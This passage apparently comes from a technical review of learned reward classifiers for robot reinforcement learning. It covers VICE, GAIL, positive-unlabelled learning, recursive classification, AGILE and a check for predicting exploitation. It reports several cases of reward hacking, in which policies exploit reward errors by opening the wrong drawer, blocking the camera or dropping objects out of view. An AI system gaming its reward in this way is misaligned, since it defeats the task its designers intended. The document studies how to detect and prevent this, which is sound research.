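The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. Policies trained in simulation ran on the arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward. The failure rate was therefore 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the true reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The success rate was 10.8% with the initial policy, 17.5% after training on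 Robometer and 20.0% after training on the true reward, but there were too few trials to establish that Robometer training had raised it.

### A check before training

The reweighting rule starts from the initial policy's behaviour, so it can help predict exploitation before any training on the reward. *CriticHack* proposes a check that runs the initial policy, labels each attempt by type of outcome, and scores all the attempts with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, the check predicts that training will make these failures more common.

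The researchers tested this by having the robot stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between these two outcomes, whereas on the drawer task it was between wrong-object failures and all attempts. Robometer tended to score cubes from one of the two positions higher. The check predicted that wrong-object failures would increase only when a similarly coloured decoy was always in that position.

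Training confirmed this. In the flagged arrangement, wrong-object failures rose from 20% to 69% under Robometer and disappeared under the true reward. With the cubes swapped, the failures fell from 18% to zero under Robometer too. They fell by the same amount in a third arrangement, where training alternated between a near-red and a blue decoy. Whether the reward model was safe to train on therefore depended on where the cubes stood.

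The check was right in all nine studies that tested it, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. This is good evidence, though it comes from only two tasks. To use the check, someone has to know which failure to look for and work out which outcomes the policy can replace with it. The initial policy also has to produce that failure often enough for its average score to be meaningful. If a policy starts leaning the book against the shelf only after thousands of attempts, the check will miss this.

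It requires between 120 and 512 labelled attempts. A simulator can label them automatically, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos. Labelling all 5,040 attempts of a training run would take at least ten times as long.

### A repair for simulated training

Training more gently did not solve the drawer problem. When training started from a second policy, wrong-object failures had already increased by the earliest checkpoint, and both these failures and successes increased at every later checkpoint. Stopping early would have reduced both. Multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a task-specific classifier, trained partly on policies' own attempts, prevented the increase in wrong-object failures.

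The researchers also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed the drawer back in its starting position, so the attempt no longer looked like progress. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the average for successes stayed at about .61.

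Training on this reward increased drawer successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on the true reward produced. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training on this reward eliminated the wrong-object failures and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer score.

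Two controls show why the reset matters. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, failed because it ruled out most successes. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer that far, and training with the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires a simulator that can restore earlier states, so it can't provide rewards for training directly on a real robot. It also corrects only false positives caused by moving an unnamed object. If the classifier accepts a book leaning in front of its slot, the error remains, because resetting the other books would leave that book where it is. Tasks that require moving an unnamed object, such as an obstacle, would probably need a different rule.

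### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

*CriticHack* cites a general theoretical result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which shows that low training error does not guarantee low *regret*. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy.

Let D(s) be the share of the training data that consists of state s, and d(s) the share of its time that a policy spends there. Let ε be the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards on the training data. For any policy, define

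C = the largest value of d(s) / D(s) over all states

This measures how badly the data under-represent the places the policy visits. When the policy moves to those places, the average error can grow by at most a factor of C, so its learned and true average rewards differ by at most Cε. The policy that training selects has a learned reward at least as high as that of the truly best policy. Its regret can therefore come only from errors about these two policies:

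regret ≤ (C_best + C_trained) × ε

Suppose the classifier is right about everything except the leaning book, which makes up 0.1% of the training data. It is then 99.9% accurate, with error ε = 0.001. A policy that spends 90% of its time with the book leaning has C = 900, so the bound on its loss is 0.9, out of a maximum average reward of 1. The loss can be this large because the classifier gives the same reward for leaning the book as for shelving it, and with discounting, leaning it earns more if that is quicker.

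If each state makes up at least a share δ of the data, C is at most 1/δ and regret is at most 2ε/δ, so a small enough error guarantees a good policy. But if the data include no leaning book, D is zero for that state and no training error, however small, guarantees a good policy. When states are camera images, the data will always leave out nearly all possible states.

Expert demonstrations cover the best policy reasonably well, so C_best can be small. We can infer little from them about C_trained, because it depends on the failures the policy discovers. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) analyses a similar imbalance in training language models from preferences, where the data cover a good choice well and a bad one poorly. It proves that reward hacking can occur even when the policy stays close to its starting point. The drawer task has the same weakness, since the initial policy already opened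 the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts and could do so more often without changing much.

One way to avoid this problem is to make the reward pessimistic, so that its errors are mostly underestimates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves, also for language models, that data covering a high-quality policy are then enough to train a good one. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a model class that contains the true reward. A pessimistic goal classifier would reject any state that differs too much from the success examples, including some states where the policy had succeeded in a new way.

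How often optimisation goes wrong depends on the task. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial environments and trained policies on imperfect versions of the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the imperfect one harder. They made the imperfect rewards by mixing in random ones, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for camera-based classifiers. But the experiments show that exploitation can occur in simple environments and without a neural network.

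### Measuring reward quality

Reward quality depends on what a policy does after training, so the basic test, used by McKinney and colleagues, is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from random starting weights, and evaluate that policy on the true task. A good policy that trained alongside the reward is weaker evidence, because the reward may have guided that policy well and still be unable to train another. They note that a reward that can't train another policy may not matter to someone who needs only one policy in one environment and can discard the reward.

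An 18% success rate could reflect a poor reward or a hard task. Comparing it with the success rate after training on the true reward for the same number of attempts helps to tell these apart. Sapora and colleagues made this comparison on BabyAI. In the drawer experiment, the same comparison showed that the extra wrong-object failures came from Robometer rather than from training in general.

The success rate alone is not enough either, because in the main drawer experiment it rose under both learned rewards even as wrong-object failures increased. The evaluation should count different kinds of failure separately, judge them from evidence that the reward does not use, such as simulator state or a person's labels, and include enough trials. In an earlier test with 40 trials per policy on the physical robot, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, but the 95%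 interval for the change ran from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of about 33. Even with 120 trials per condition, the estimate was uncertain by about 10 points either way. A count of the expert examples used to train a classifier does not include the labels needed for this evaluation.

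## Drawing negative examples from the policy's own attempts

Expert recordings lack the failures that matter most, but the policy produces them as it practises. If the policy learns to lean the book against the shelf, its next hundred attempts will contain thousands of images of leaning books. Retraining the classifier with these images as negatives should remove the reward for leaning, without extra work from the expert.

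The Stanford lecture presents drawing negatives from the policy's own attempts as a change to the frozen-classifier recipe. After each round of attempts, the method adds every state the policy visited to the negative examples, then trains the classifier on the enlarged set before the next round. Researchers call a classifier that separates expert data from a policy's data a *discriminator*.

### The VICE training loop

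Fu and colleagues call their version VICE, short for variational inverse control with events. It starts with a set of success examples and an untrained policy, then repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to output 1 for the success examples and 0 for the recordings.
3. Update the policy, using the discriminator to compute the reward.

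Nobody checks whether a recording shows a success, so every recording counts as a negative.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / ( p(s, a) + π(a | s) )

A neural network learns p(s, a), which is proportional to the probability that the task is achieved. The policy supplies π(a | s), the probability it gives to the action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), and substituting for D turns this into

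log p(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The first term favours states where the task looks achieved. The second favours actions that the policy rarely takes, which keeps it exploring. If the task only needs to be done once, the ANY rule replaces the sum of the first term over the episode.

### What the discriminator converges to

Suppose each training batch contains equal numbers of success examples and policy states. Let p_E be the share of success examples that show a particular state, and p_π the share of the policy's states that do. That state contributes

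p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D)

to the quantity that logistic regression maximises. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E / D = p_π / (1 − D), so

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p_E / p_π, and the reward becomes

log D − log(1 − D) = log( p_E / p_π )

Take a state that makes up 20% of the success examples, such as the book upright in the left slot. As the policy gets better at reaching it, the reward for being there falls:

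| Share of policy states (p_π) | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |

For a leaning book, p_E is 0, so D should fall to 0 as soon as leaning books appear among the policy's states. The loop corrects false positives this way, but it can't correct mistakes in the positives. In the earlier example, 100 of the 250 positives wrongly showed the book at the mouth of the slot, so p_E for that near miss is 0.4. A policy that spends a tenth of its time there still gets D = 0.8.

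According to the lecture, with balanced batches the output for successful states should stay at 0.5 or higher. This is true if the classifier treats all successes alike, but the output for a particular success can fall below 0.5. Suppose half of the examples show the left slot and half the right, while the policy's states all show the left. The optimal output for the left slot is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, and the reward pushes the policy towards the right slot even though either slot counts as a success.

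Because of VICE's fixed form, the network has to learn p(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / p_π(s) to reach the optimum. This ratio depends on how often the policy visits the state, which has no bearing on whether a book is in its slot. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their derivation ignores changes in the policy's state distribution, and that the negatives are therefore biased.

### How well it worked

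Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze, and the policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of it from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a goal 3 metres away. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, using images and joint readings. The frozen classifier in the comparison was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and all the negatives came from a random policy. The true success signal was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere.

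The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, with the ALL query first and the ANY query second.

| Task | Success states | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 / 3.93 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 1.61 / 1.01 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

With the frozen classifier, the ant ended up about as far from the goal as it started, or farther. VICE did better than the frozen classifier on all three tasks, and better than the true signal on Ant and Pusher. The Ant results for the true signal vary greatly between runs (the spread is 1.35 for one query and 1.55 for the other), but the Pusher result is consistent.

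A learned reward can work better than the true one by giving partial credit before the policy first reaches the goal region. On Pusher, VICE performed about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances between arm, cylinder and target. The optimum derived above doesn't explain the partial credit, since it gives D = 0 to any state missing from the success examples. The network probably gives partial credit because it is smooth and a cylinder near the target looks similar to one on it.

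The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because VICE's discriminator also has its special form and trains on much more data. The method also needs many samples and success examples. Ant and Pusher each ran for 1,000 rounds with a batch of 10,000, or about 10 million samples, which would take nearly 12 days on a robot acting ten times a second. Photographing 10,000 success states at one every ten seconds would take about 28 hours. Singh and colleagues later reduced both requirements by reusing old experience and adding label queries.

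The lecture also includes results from Sharma and colleagues' system on a real robot. With 50 demonstrations, copying the expert's actions succeeded in 26% of trials, while reinforcement learning with a learned classifier succeeded in 62%. According to the slide, it is important to regularise the classifier, which means limiting how closely it can fit its training data.

### Matching whole demonstrations

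The same loop can teach a policy to imitate everything the expert does. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this method, known as GAIL, two years before VICE. GAIL's positive examples are all the state-action pairs in the demonstrations, including those in which the hand is still reaching for the book.

Putting the optimal D back into the discriminator's objective shows what the policy learns to match. With m as the average of p_E and p_π, now taken over state-action pairs, the objective equals

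KL(p_E ‖ m) + KL(p_π ‖ m) − log 4

The two KL terms are a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and they are zero only if the distributions are identical. Training the policy to reduce this quantity therefore pushes it to visit the same states as the expert, and to take the same actions there, equally often. (Ho and Ermon label the policy's data 1 and the expert's 0, so D has the opposite meaning in their formulas.)

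GAIL can therefore learn behavior that pictures of the end result don't show, such as lifting the book clear of the vase. But it also gives the robot no reward when the robot takes a quicker route than the expert's.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The expert recordings came from policies they had trained on the true reward, and each contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one arm-reaching task. Although GAIL used few expert recordings, it needed a lot of practice, about as much as training the experts on the true reward.

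### When successes become negatives

The fall in reward as the policy improves is harmless in theory, because a policy that matches the expert has nothing left to learn. In practice, a neural network trained on a few dozen recordings can often tell the expert's images from the policy's by irrelevant details. If the expert recorded the demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the network may be able to separate them by the light on the shelf. No success example shows a shelved book in afternoon light, so p_E is 0 for that image and a correct attempt can score as low as a failed one.

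Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used four BabyAI levels to measure the harm from labeling the policy's successful episodes as negative. They call these episodes false negatives, although the error is in the training label rather than the classifier's output. Their discriminator takes a whole episode and its instruction as input, and the policy gets its reward at the last step. GAIL in this basic form solved none of the four levels.

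They then used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the negatives, without using it to train the policy. Learning became at least ten times more sample-efficient. This is strong evidence that the mislabelled successes were a major cause of the failure, at least in BabyAI. The same problem may have contributed to GAIL's poor result in Sapora and colleagues' comparison.

Filtering with the true reward is useful only for diagnosing the problem, since anyone who had that reward wouldn't need a discriminator. As a practical alternative, Żołna and colleagues propose pairing an episode with a wrong instruction. An episode that ends at the yellow key is a success for "go to the yellow key" but almost certainly a failure for "put the green ball next to the red key". Even a perfect policy therefore supplies mostly genuine negatives.

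This method creates two new weaknesses. If all the negatives are expert episodes with wrong instructions, the discriminator never trains on the policy's behaviour, so the policy can exploit its errors. If they are the policy's episodes, the discriminator may detect a wrong instruction from the first frame, for example because the room contains no green ball, without using what the agent did. Żołna and colleagues therefore add a second discriminator. One version compares the policy's episodes with the expert's without the instruction, and another learns to distinguish finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With these additions, the policy approached a 100% success rate. The method needs a set of different instructions, so it doesn't work for a robot that only shelves books.

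Simpler remedies keep likely successes out of the negatives. One ends an episode early when the policy is doing well, so that the episode contributes fewer successful states. AGILE, another method for following instructions, discards the highest-scoring negatives.

### Treating attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the policy's attempts shouldn't count as negatives at all. They are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in this mixture. If someone had sorted the attempts, the natural training loss would be

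η · E_success[−log D] + (1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)]

Nobody has sorted them, but the average over all the policy's states is η times the average over successes plus 1 − η times the average over failures. If the policy's successes look like the expert's, the expert's examples can stand in for them:

(1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)] = E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_E[−log(1 − D)]

Substituting this gives a loss that needs no labelled failures:

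η · E_E[−log D] + ( E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_E[−log(1 − D)] )

The subtraction cancels the penalty for accepting successes among the policy's attempts. Minimising the loss separately for each state shows how far this works. The terms for one state are

−η p_E log D − (p_π − η p_E) log(1 − D)

If p_π is larger than η p_E, the minimum is at D = η p_E / p_π. Otherwise the loss keeps falling as D approaches 1. The optimum is therefore

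D = min( 1, η p_E / p_π )

When the policy matches the expert, this gives D = η. Xu and Denil held η fixed and found that 0.5 worked best. With that value, D is 0.5 for a success under a perfect policy, the same as without the correction. The table compares the optimal D for a success state at different stages of training, assuming that the policy's successes have the same distribution as the expert's.

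| Successes among policy states | Ordinary discriminator | Corrected, η = 0.5 | Corrected, η = true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

With η fixed at 0.5, the correction removes the flaw until half of the policy's states are successes, and then the flaw gradually returns. It would disappear completely only if η rose with the policy's success rate, which Xu and Denil say it should, but they leave this to future work. Updating η would require estimating how often the policy succeeds, which is part of what the classifier was meant to learn. Labelling 100 random states would give an estimate accurate to about 10 percentage points.

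The derivation also fails for successes that the expert never demonstrated. If no example shows the book in the right slot, p_E is 0 there, so D is also 0 for any value of η.

Xu and Denil's training rule also discourages the discriminator from rejecting every attempt because of an irrelevant detail such as lighting. The expression in brackets estimates the loss on failures, whose true value can't be negative. A large network can make the estimate negative by memorising the demonstrations, and the rule stops it from falling much below zero. Suppose the discriminator gives every demonstration 0.9, so that −log(1 − D) is 2.3. If it gives every policy state 0, the expression is 0 − 0.5 × 2.3, or −1.15, which breaks the rule. If it gives half of them 0.9 and the rest 0, the expression is zero, which the rule allows. Which attempts count as successes depends on what the network treats as similar,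 not on the rule.

Xu and Denil tested the corrected method on a simulated walker and two simulated arm tasks, lifting an object and stacking one cube on another. They used 50 expert trajectories each for the walker and for lifting, and 200 for stacking. The discriminators took images as input. All methods did well on the walker. On lifting, GAIL without regularisation failed from the start, while the corrected method reached near-expert performance and learned faster than a heavily regularised GAIL. On stacking, the corrected method fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

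They also checked the discriminators on demonstrations held out from training. As the policy improved on the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer of the held-out demonstrations while still accepting all the ones it had trained on, which is direct evidence of memorisation. The corrected discriminator accepted every demonstration in both sets and rejected nearly all of a separate set of failures. The share of the policy's own states that the corrected discriminator accepted rose during training and ended near η.

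The correction helped considerably, even with a fixed η. One likely reason is that the unlabelled data came from a buffer that included earlier attempts, so its share of successes rose more slowly than the policy's current success rate. Still, on lifting, low values of η made the discriminator reject almost everything, and high values made it accept almost everything. Xu and Denil found 0.5 by trying several values and comparing the resulting policies, which requires some measure of true success. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss, also with η = 0.5 throughout. Its agent learns from existing recordings, so the share of successes doesn't change during training, though it need not be 50%.

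The same idea can stop policies from exploiting a frozen reward model. Xu and Denil first trained a reward model on states labelled with their true rewards. Policies exploited it by holding a walking pose without moving, dropping the object while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and blocking the camera's view of the cube. Xu and Denil then trained a separate discriminator to recognise states similar to the labelled ones, treating the policy's states as unlabelled, and set the reward to 0 wherever the discriminator's output was 0.5 or less. On lifting, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models was less effective, because none of the models was reliable in unfamiliar states.

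### Harder negatives, then a frozen reward

The flaw grows with the policy's success rate, so another option is to update the reward only while the policy is still bad. Sonwa, Hansen and Belilovsky (2023) tested this in *Imitation from Observation With Bootstrapped Contrastive Learning* with a method called BootIfOL, which bases the reward on a distance instead of a success probability. At each step, a network converts the video of the policy's attempt so far into a list of numbers. The reward is minus the distance between this list and the list for an expert video of the same length.

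BootIfOL trains a network to pull expert videos together and push other videos away from them. The other videos come from a random policy at first, then from the agent's own attempts once it starts to learn, so the negatives gradually become harder. BootIfOL updates the network for the first 375,000 of 1.55 million training steps and then freezes it.

On a simulated arm-reaching task, Reacher Hard, Sonwa and colleagues varied when the updates stopped:

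- With no updates after the random negatives, the policy didn't learn.
- With updates for 375,000 steps, it came close to the expert's score.
- With updates throughout, it improved at first and then collapsed.

The initial training on random negatives was also necessary for good performance. Without it, updating the network throughout produced some progress, but much less.

We would expect this collapse if successful attempts were entering the negatives, and the network did become less able to distinguish expert videos from the agent's. But Sonwa and colleagues attribute the collapse to the constantly changing encoding of the videos, and their experiment doesn't test the two causes separately. The evidence comes from one task, with five evaluation episodes for each measurement. Someone also has to choose when to freeze the network, and the policy can then exploit any remaining errors.

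BootIfOL used 5,000 expert videos per task, or 1,500 with a pretrained image network. All came from trained policies, because recording that many by hand would be impractical. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, BootIfOL scored 0.99 on Reacher Hard and 0.74 on making a one-legged robot stand. It scored only 0.13 on turning an object with a finger and 0.06 on running, so harder negatives didn't make up for all of the reward's other errors.

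### Changes to the loop in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the basic loop, and much of it tries to make training more stable. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested a discriminator for imitating movement by training a policy for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then pausing the policy's training while the discriminator continued to train. The rewards remained unstable even though the policy's behaviour no longer changed. The paper replaces the discriminator with an energy function, which scores how typical a movement is of the expert.

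Part of the instability comes from the formula that turns D into a reward, which in GAIL is often −log(1 − D). Raising D from 0.5 to 0.505 adds 0.01 to this reward, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 0.7. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) identifies this sensitivity to small changes as a cause of unstable learning. The formula also never gives a negative reward, so an agent can earn more by prolonging an episode than by finishing the task. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better formulas.

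Other methods rely less on the discriminator. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) uses adversarial training only sparingly, to refine the policy, because the discriminator depends heavily on how well the expert data cover the task. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) combines the discriminator's reward with a training signal based on a teacher policy's actions. The teacher's signal should still guide the policy when the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's attempts from the expert examples.

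*TAD* (2026) uses a discriminator to train a robot policy, with recorded trajectories from another policy as the expert examples. It converts the discriminator's output, D, into a reward with the same log-odds formula as VICE. The discriminator also trains on stored data from earlier rounds, while the policy learns only from its latest attempts. The rewards for those attempts stay fixed during the policy update.

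Some recent robot systems avoid unlabelled negatives. *WMPO* (2025), which trains policies inside a learned video model, first sorts real attempts into successes and failures. The last clip of each successful attempt is a positive. Negatives come from any part of a failed attempt, or from clips of a successful one that end at least one clip length before its last frame, so the policy's successful endings never become negatives. But if the robot shelves the book early and the recording continues, some earlier clips that show a success will be labelled negative. The frozen classifier that Johannsmeier and Narang use also avoids unlabelled negatives, but the operator has to stage its near misses by hand.

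## How many expert examples are needed: experiments and bounds

The expert has to supply the positive examples whether the near misses come from the policy or from an operator. Most studies use a single number of success examples per task. Singh and colleagues gave 80 for the book task, and VICE used between 500 and 10,000 in simulation. These numbers were enough, but a tenth as many might also have been enough. Testing this requires training the same method again with fewer examples. Two studies, from 2018 and 2021, did so and found requirements ranging from one example to more than 100,000.

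### Recursive classification

Recursive classification, the method in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, needs no separate goal classifier. It trains a network C(s, a) to estimate whether the task will be achieved later if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The researchers define C so that

C / (1 − C) = probability of success at a future step

The future step is random, with nearer steps more likely, and the policy learns to choose actions that make C large.

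The network learns from success examples and from the robot's own recorded steps, without labelled failures. For a success example, the target is 1. For a recorded step from s to s′, let w be the value of C / (1 − C) at s′. The target for s is then

γw / (1 + γw)

Fitting this target makes C / (1 − C) at s equal to γw. Suppose w is 0.5 when the book is at the mouth of the slot, and γ is 0.99. The ratio is then 0.495 one step earlier and 0.490 the step before that. The estimate spreads backwards from the success examples and falls by 1% per step.

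The researchers prove that the method converges when the number of states is finite and a table replaces the network. It then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is proportional to the probability that the current state achieves the task. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and the researchers report that C was poorly calibrated even when the policy worked well.

One ambiguity remains however many success examples there are. By Bayes' rule,

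p(achieved | s) = p(s | achieved) · p(achieved) / p(s)

Success examples show only how common each state is among successes, p(s | achieved). Suppose 90 of 100 pictures show a book on a shelf at eye level and 10 show one near the floor. Books near the floor may often count as failures, or the person may have rarely bent down. The pictures fit both explanations because they don't show how often the person used each shelf, p(s).

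By default, recursive classification assumes that the person visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's data. A robot that works mostly near the floor would then rate eye level as the better place for a book, even if it can hardly reach that high. A thousand pictures with the same split would produce the same result.

The researchers also analyse a worst-case assumption about the person's habits, under which the best policy tries to reach many of the success examples, not only the easiest. They found similar behaviour in a small navigation task with two clusters of success examples. With a fixed set of recorded steps, the agent went straight to the nearer cluster. When it kept adding its own attempts to the data, it visited both, because C falls for states that become common in the recordings. In the earlier example, the same mechanism made the discriminator push the policy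 from the left slot to the right one.

### From 200 examples down to one

The main experiments used 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks. The network received positions rather than camera images. Recursive classification did better than every other method tested, including VICE and two versions of positive-unlabelled learning. The other methods made no progress on hammering a nail or moving an object between bins.

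The researchers then reduced the number of examples on three tasks. About 100 examples for reaching, 20 for pushing a puck and one for opening a drawer gave results comparable to those with 200. These thresholds are rough because the results are averages over five training runs, plotted without their spread.

This order may come from how the researchers generated the examples, though they give no explanation themselves. It can't come from the difficulty of the movement, since reaching is the simplest of the three. For the drawer, they put the gripper on the handle and varied only how far the drawer was open. For pushing, they placed the puck anywhere in a small square, so its position varied in two dimensions. In the image-based versions of reaching, they placed the gripper at an object whose position or size changed between episodes. If the target also moved in the version with fewer examples,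 the network had to learn a relation between gripper and object, and one example can't show which parts of a scene matter.

Tasks also differ in how much a false negative harms the policy. A policy needs only one rewarded way to succeed from each start. If the single example shows the drawer half open, a network that rejects every other position can still train a good policy, because the robot can always pull the drawer to that position. The researchers scored the policy by how far it opened the drawer, so missing the exact position in the example lowered its score only a little.

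The book task could fall on either side. If the left slot is always free, one picture of a book in it may be enough. If there are ten slots and a different one is free each time, the classifier has to accept all ten. With pictures of randomly chosen slots, it takes

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29

pictures on average before every slot has appeared once. A network that recognises an unseen slot from its similarity to the others would need fewer.

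Recursive classification failed when its success examples were random demonstration frames, most of which show the task unfinished. SQIL, an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 to every state in a demonstration, also did worse with random demonstration states than with success examples, although its designers intended it for demonstrations. Success examples from the ends of demonstrations did work, and for the door-opening and hammering tasks the researchers took them from the last 50 observations of each demonstration.

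Replacing the success examples with a fresh set every 100,000 training iterations made no difference, so 200 were probably enough to represent success on the tasks tested. Adding the starting state as an explicit negative example had little effect on hammering and worsened results on the door task.

All these counts assume that the network receives the positions of objects. With camera images, recursive classification learned to reach for objects and to clear one off a table, but every method tested failed on image versions of the harder tasks. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning long-term predictions from images, so more success examples might not have helped.

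### One classifier for 990 instructions

A robot that follows instructions needs a classifier that takes the instruction as input, so the examples have to cover the language as well as the scenes. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier with a method called AGILE. Each positive example is an instruction paired with an image of a state that fulfils it. The negatives are states from the policy's recent attempts, paired with the instruction the policy was following. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.5.

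As in other adversarial methods, the policy's successes end up among the negatives. AGILE therefore ranks the policy's states by the classifier's output, discards the highest-scoring ones and uses the rest as negatives. Discarding 75% worked best, which means drawing 512 states to get 128 negatives for a training batch.

Discarding such a large share makes sense if the policy stays at the goal after reaching it. Episodes in the main task last 30 steps, so if a good policy reaches the goal in ten, two thirds of its states are successes. Discarding the top 75% removes all of them if they score highest. Discarding only 50% would leave successes as 17 of every 50 remaining negatives. Consistent with this, Bahdanau and colleagues found that when they discarded less, learning began faster, but performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

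The rule also has a drawback because early in training, when few states are successes, most of the states it discards are failures. It discards near misses first because they score highest. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too much deprives the classifier of its most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning the share for each task. Like Xu and Denil's choice of η, this tuning requires some measure of true success.

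In the main task, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid, picking up coloured blocks and putting them down. A typical instruction, written in a formal language, is to put a red circle directly above a blue square. There are 990 instructions, built from three colours, three shapes and five spatial relations. The classifier had to learn from the examples that "above" means in the cell immediately above.

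With enough examples, AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, but only when it was also trained to predict rewards. Without that extra training, it learned more slowly than AGILE's policy. In the first 20 million steps, between 20% and 50% of AGILE's rewards were false positives, depending on the share of states discarded. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these early false positives helped the policy start learning. AGILE's classifier eliminated most of them as it continued to train, whereas a frozen classifier would keep producing them.

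They then varied the number of examples. With 8,000, the success rate reached about 60%, and the best results took as many as 130,000. These success rates are the highest reached during training, averaged over repeated runs. They are somewhat optimistic, because someone without the true reward couldn't tell when to stop training.

Across 990 instructions, 8,000 examples average about eight per instruction, and 130,000 average about 131. This doesn't mean that eight examples can teach a classifier one isolated instruction, because the instructions share words. Every instruction contains one of the five relations, so each relation appears about 1,600 times on average in 8,000 examples.

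A test on unseen instructions confirms how much the sharing matters. Bahdanau and colleagues removed 99 instructions, a tenth of the total, from training. Without any examples of these, the policy learned to follow them as well as the others. The network's design probably helped. It has 12 modules, one for each colour, shape and relation plus one for the agent, connected according to the instruction's grammar. A more general network that read the instruction as a sequence of symbols reached 97.5% on the full set of instructions, but Bahdanau and colleagues report no test of it on unseen ones.

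The classifier also transferred to a changed environment. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, and the policy's success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the classifier and trained the policy further on the classifier's rewards, which raised success to 69.3% without new expert examples. Nearly all of these instructions could still be carried out, but there is no policy trained on the true reward for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the classifier or the policy limited the recovery.

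### Arranging blocks into shapes

In a second task, each instruction names an arrangement of four blocks, such as a line, a circle or a "snake", and may also name their colour. There are 36 instructions, but about 390 million states fulfil one of them, because a shape can appear anywhere on the grid, rotated or reflected, with other blocks scattered around it. A program generated 100,000 positive examples, or about 2,800 per instruction and 0.03% of the goal states.

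Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward function for this task, so they judged 200 final states by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them, give or take about 7 percentage points. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks and 24% of episodes with four extra blocks of another colour in the way. When it failed, it had usually moved towards the right shape but got stuck behind the other blocks, which suggests that the failures came more from the policy than from the classifier.

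They trained ten policy-classifier pairs for each type of episode and picked the pair whose policy received the highest learned reward. This criterion is risky because a policy that exploits the classifier would also score well. The 92% shows that the chosen policy didn't do this in the four-block episodes.

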